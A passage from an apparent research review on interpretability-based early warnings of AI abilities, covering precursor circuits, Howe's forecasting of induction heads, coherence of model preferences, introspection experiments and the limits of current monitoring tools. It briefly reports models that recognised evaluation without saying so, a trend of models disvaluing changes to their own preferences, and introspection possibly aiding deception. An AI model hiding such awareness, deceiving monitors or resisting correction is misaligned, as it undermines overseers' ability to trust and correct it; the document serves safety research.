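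The methods worked. Of the 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. When the team copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

The team had less success explaining what the components do. They identified "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it, and suspected that these heads pick out the nth item in a list. A simplified, three-dimensional version of the heads' attention worked as well as the original when the options were labelled A to D. It worked only partly with random letters, and the heads did not seem to contribute at all when the labels were numbers. The evidence about earlier steps in the circuit was preliminary, and the team did not study how the model determines which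 answer is right.

One part of Chinchilla's circuit does resemble part of a circuit in GPT-2 medium, although Chinchilla is about 200 times as large. Chinchilla's correct letter heads depend on other heads that bring information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues called these content gatherers, and Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for heads with a similar role in GPT-2 medium. This type of head may therefore recur over a very wide range of sizes, but the two teams studied different tasks and noticed the resemblance only after finding both circuits.

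## Internal precursors as advance warning

If a circuit forms before the ability it supports, developers could use it as an early warning of that ability. In Pythia, for example, name-mover heads formed during or just before the models learned indirect object identification. To use such a head as a warning, developers would have to recognise it when it forms and know how soon the ability will follow.

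### What a warning has to deliver

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a 2026 study by Gunner Levi Howe, scores warnings much like weather forecasts. The event needs an exact definition, such as a test score passing a fixed value. The lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of training runs in which the alarm goes off but the event never happens.

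Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Suppose an alarm goes off at step 1,000 of every run, and the ability appears near step 5,000 in all of them. The alarm precedes the ability by about 4,000 steps every time, but it would also have gone off for a model that never gained the ability. Howe therefore created negative runs, in which the model could not learn the ability because the data or the architecture lacked something necessary for it.

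An alarm can also correctly rank runs by when the event occurs and still be useless as a warning if it goes off only as the event happens. Researchers therefore have to report both ranking and lead time.

For a forecast across model sizes, the lead would be measured in model size instead of time. A signal might appear in a 7-billion-parameter model and the ability only at 70 billion parameters. The negative cases would be model families in which the signal appears but the ability never does.

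### Previous-token heads before induction heads

Howe tried to forecast when a model would learn to continue repeated sequences. Induction heads continue these sequences using the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. The event to be forecast was an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated text at two consecutive checks. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the preceding token reached 0.10.

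The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event times, and the alarms came a median of 975 steps early, or about 15% of the time to the event. A threshold on training loss gave the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight. In at least one run, loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the event. The slow early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with the event time (−0.03).

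The forecast was also much more precise than a simple guess. Guessing the midpoint of the full range of event times could have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of about 300 steps, and the event fell inside it in all 15 of the others. The alarm never went off in 15 negative runs, ten with no repetition in the training text and five with a one-layer model.

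### Blind tests and a language built to cause false alarms

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and applied it to new runs. The event fell inside the forecast interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three negative runs. The new language was a fairly mild change, since it had different probabilities for which token follows which but the same kind of structure as the first.

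The next language was designed to make the rule fail. In it, the preceding token helps predict the next one even where nothing repeats, so a model benefits from a previous-token head whether or not it can learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 negative runs.

Howe repaired the rule by also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same check. The new rule gave no false alarms in the 10 negative runs. It ranked 10 other runs perfectly by event time, and its alarms came a median of 1,900 steps before the event. The warning is no longer purely internal, because it also depends on the model's output.

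The fixed lead of 975 steps failed too. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the amount of text per training step) made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came after 84% of the time to the event:

time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe noticed this relation only after seeing the runs, then tested it on five new runs with a new learning rate. The forecast interval was 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, so an alarm at step 10,000 would predict an event between steps 11,100 and 13,600. All five events fell within their forecast intervals. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84%.

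### A failed warning without a known mechanism

All these warning methods require knowing which circuit to watch. A more general method would detect that some change was coming without requiring us to know what the model was about to learn. Howe tried this on small networks that grok, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule.

One such alarm, based on patterns in the activations, at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps, but it failed the follow-up test that Howe had specified in advance. It went off in new runs where the networks had learned the wrong structure, and it mainly detected the changes Howe had made to speed up or delay grokking.

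In these networks, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms had a median lead of 10,400 steps under normal training, but it lost that lead when Howe changed the training method. The change disrupted the signals it had used to avoid false alarms. A monitor can therefore seem reliable in testing and then fail when developers change the training method.

### Evidence from released models

Howe's main result comes from a single-author study of one ability in two-layer models trained on one consumer graphics card. It concerns time within a training run, not model size. Howe also checked the order of events in released models with up to about a billion parameters, and the previous-token head came first in the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. In OLMo 2, the head was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the model still could not copy. The next public checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens,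 so the length of the lead is unknown.

The Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all gained induction heads between the checkpoints at about 1 and 2 billion tokens. A developer who had watched only the smallest could have predicted the timing in the other two to within a factor of two. The timing probably matched because the models shared a batch size and context length. Howe reports that earlier researchers had used these two settings to predict when induction heads form. If that is why the timing matched, the prediction would fail for a larger model trained with different settings.

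### Coherent preferences in larger models

A warning that larger models will hold consistent goals of their own would be more useful to a developer than a warning about induction heads, which are not dangerous in themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a trend toward such goals in 23 models. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".

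They then tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices left out of the fit, the more coherent the preferences are.

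Its accuracy rose steadily with scale. Larger models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples of options, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also tended to give lower utility to futures in which their own strongly held preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

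Linear probes trained on the activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility also explained the choices better in larger models, and their accuracy came close to that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

These are trends across models the researchers had already measured, not forecasts for untested ones. Many of the graphs also order the models by their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of by size. One measure was the gap between a model's utility for an uncertain event and the average utility of the event's possible results. This gap had a correlation of −0.68 with the MMLU score, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

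Some of the rise in coherence could come from the method. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A weak model that always answers "A" would then seem to have no preference, so larger models might look more decisive partly because they are less biased towards one letter. The probe trend has a similar problem because the probe's labels come from the model's own choices. If a small model chooses inconsistently, a probe will score poorly however much information the model's activations contain.

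A later criticism of other studies, made in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), also applies to these probes. The paper re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. In one, the label recorded how strongly Gemma 3 27B favoured its own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt. On one version of the task, the model predicted the label with 48% accuracy, while a simple classifier reached 57% using only the stored vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. A utility probe might likewise succeed by recognising words such as "pet", and running it on the stored vectors would show how much of its accuracy comes from that.

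### Reports about injected concepts

In this research, introspection is a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal state. It could make models' explanations of their behaviour more trustworthy, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests it might also help a model deceive.

Lindsey tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations by adding a concept's direction to them and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. These were the most capable of the nine Claude models tested and generally did best, but among the others the trend with capability was irregular and depended on post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

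Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this test does not work on small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an injection made the answer "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, a task where guessing is right 10% of the time. They also trained the models on this task.

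| Llama model | Best setting | Average over settings | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.4% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 100% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 100% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

At the best combination of layer and injection strength, the ability seems to appear suddenly between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Averaged over all combinations, it rises slowly and stays close to guessing. In a separate evaluation, the best combinations gave about 65% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88% for the 8-billion one, so the shape of the trend is uncertain even at the best combination. After training, the smallest model did best, which no trend fitted to the untrained models would have predicted.

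Hahami and colleagues' results for Gemma 4 are more regular. When asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, the models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters were right roughly 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. A power law fitted to the error of the two smaller models predicts about 97% accuracy for the largest, which is closer to the measured 95% than the 90% predicted by assuming no change. But the researchers made no such forecast, and the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only 4 billion parameters on each token.

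### Signals that do not reach the output

A model can carry information about an injection that its answers do not reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed one message, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the answers alone suggested that the model could not detect injections.

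They then used the logit lens, which applies the language-model head to an earlier layer as if it were the last. The signal peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. A prompt explaining how a model could access its earlier states brought much of the signal into the output. With this prompt, the output probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

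Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that detection of injected concepts was stronger inside two larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, than in their answers. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, commonly apples.

Such a hidden signal is a limited warning, because it shows that a different prompt might bring out an ability in the same model but not that a larger model will have it. The prompt that helps also varies between models. With Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' explanatory text, balanced accuracy was 70% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 89% in Qwen2.5 72B. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the same text lowered balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

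It is also unclear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. They may therefore detect only that something is unusual. A trend in detection rates would then predict how well a larger model detects anomalies rather than how well it monitors its own state.

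### Obstacles to a warning across sizes

Howe could choose a precursor because earlier researchers had worked out how induction heads operate. Researchers don't know the mechanisms behind most abilities that worry safety teams. Introspection is a partial exception. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injections to a two-stage circuit. Features called evidence carriers respond to an injection and suppress "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A developer could now check whether evidence carriers form before a new model's reports become accurate. But the researchers found the circuit in a model that already had the ability, so nobody could have used it to predict the first case of that ability.

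Post-training can create an ability without any change in size. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The chat version detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms, and removing the direction linked to refusals raised this to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. In OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues found that the ability first appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so a size trend in base models would not have shown it. Lie detectors that worked on prompted lies similarly failed on models trained to deceive.

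Changes to the pretraining recipe cause the same difficulty. Howe's lead time changed with the learning rate, and different training choices removed the outlier dimensions that had seemed to appear when models reached 6.7 billion parameters. A developer can measure such effects in small models, but only for changes it already plans to make.

Access is another obstacle. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same models, because only Anthropic can read or change those models' activations. Developers usually train a frontier model only once, so they have no runs of the same size in which an ability failed to form, and they need such runs to estimate a false-alarm rate. Howe suggests that they build a collection of runs in which a particular ability cannot form. Using smaller models would make this affordable, but the false-alarm rate would then have to hold for the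 larger model.

### The reliability of current tools

A warning based on a model's internals cannot be more reliable than the measurements behind it. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully. It was having more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

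Such tools are needed more as newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The text tools include the natural language autoencoders described earlier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and confirmed these cases with other methods. This approach gives researchers warning before a model is deployed but not before it is trained, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of that model.

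Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, warning that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

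Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an influential early image model. After ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider claim a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could look for precursors among a model's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder for each new size.
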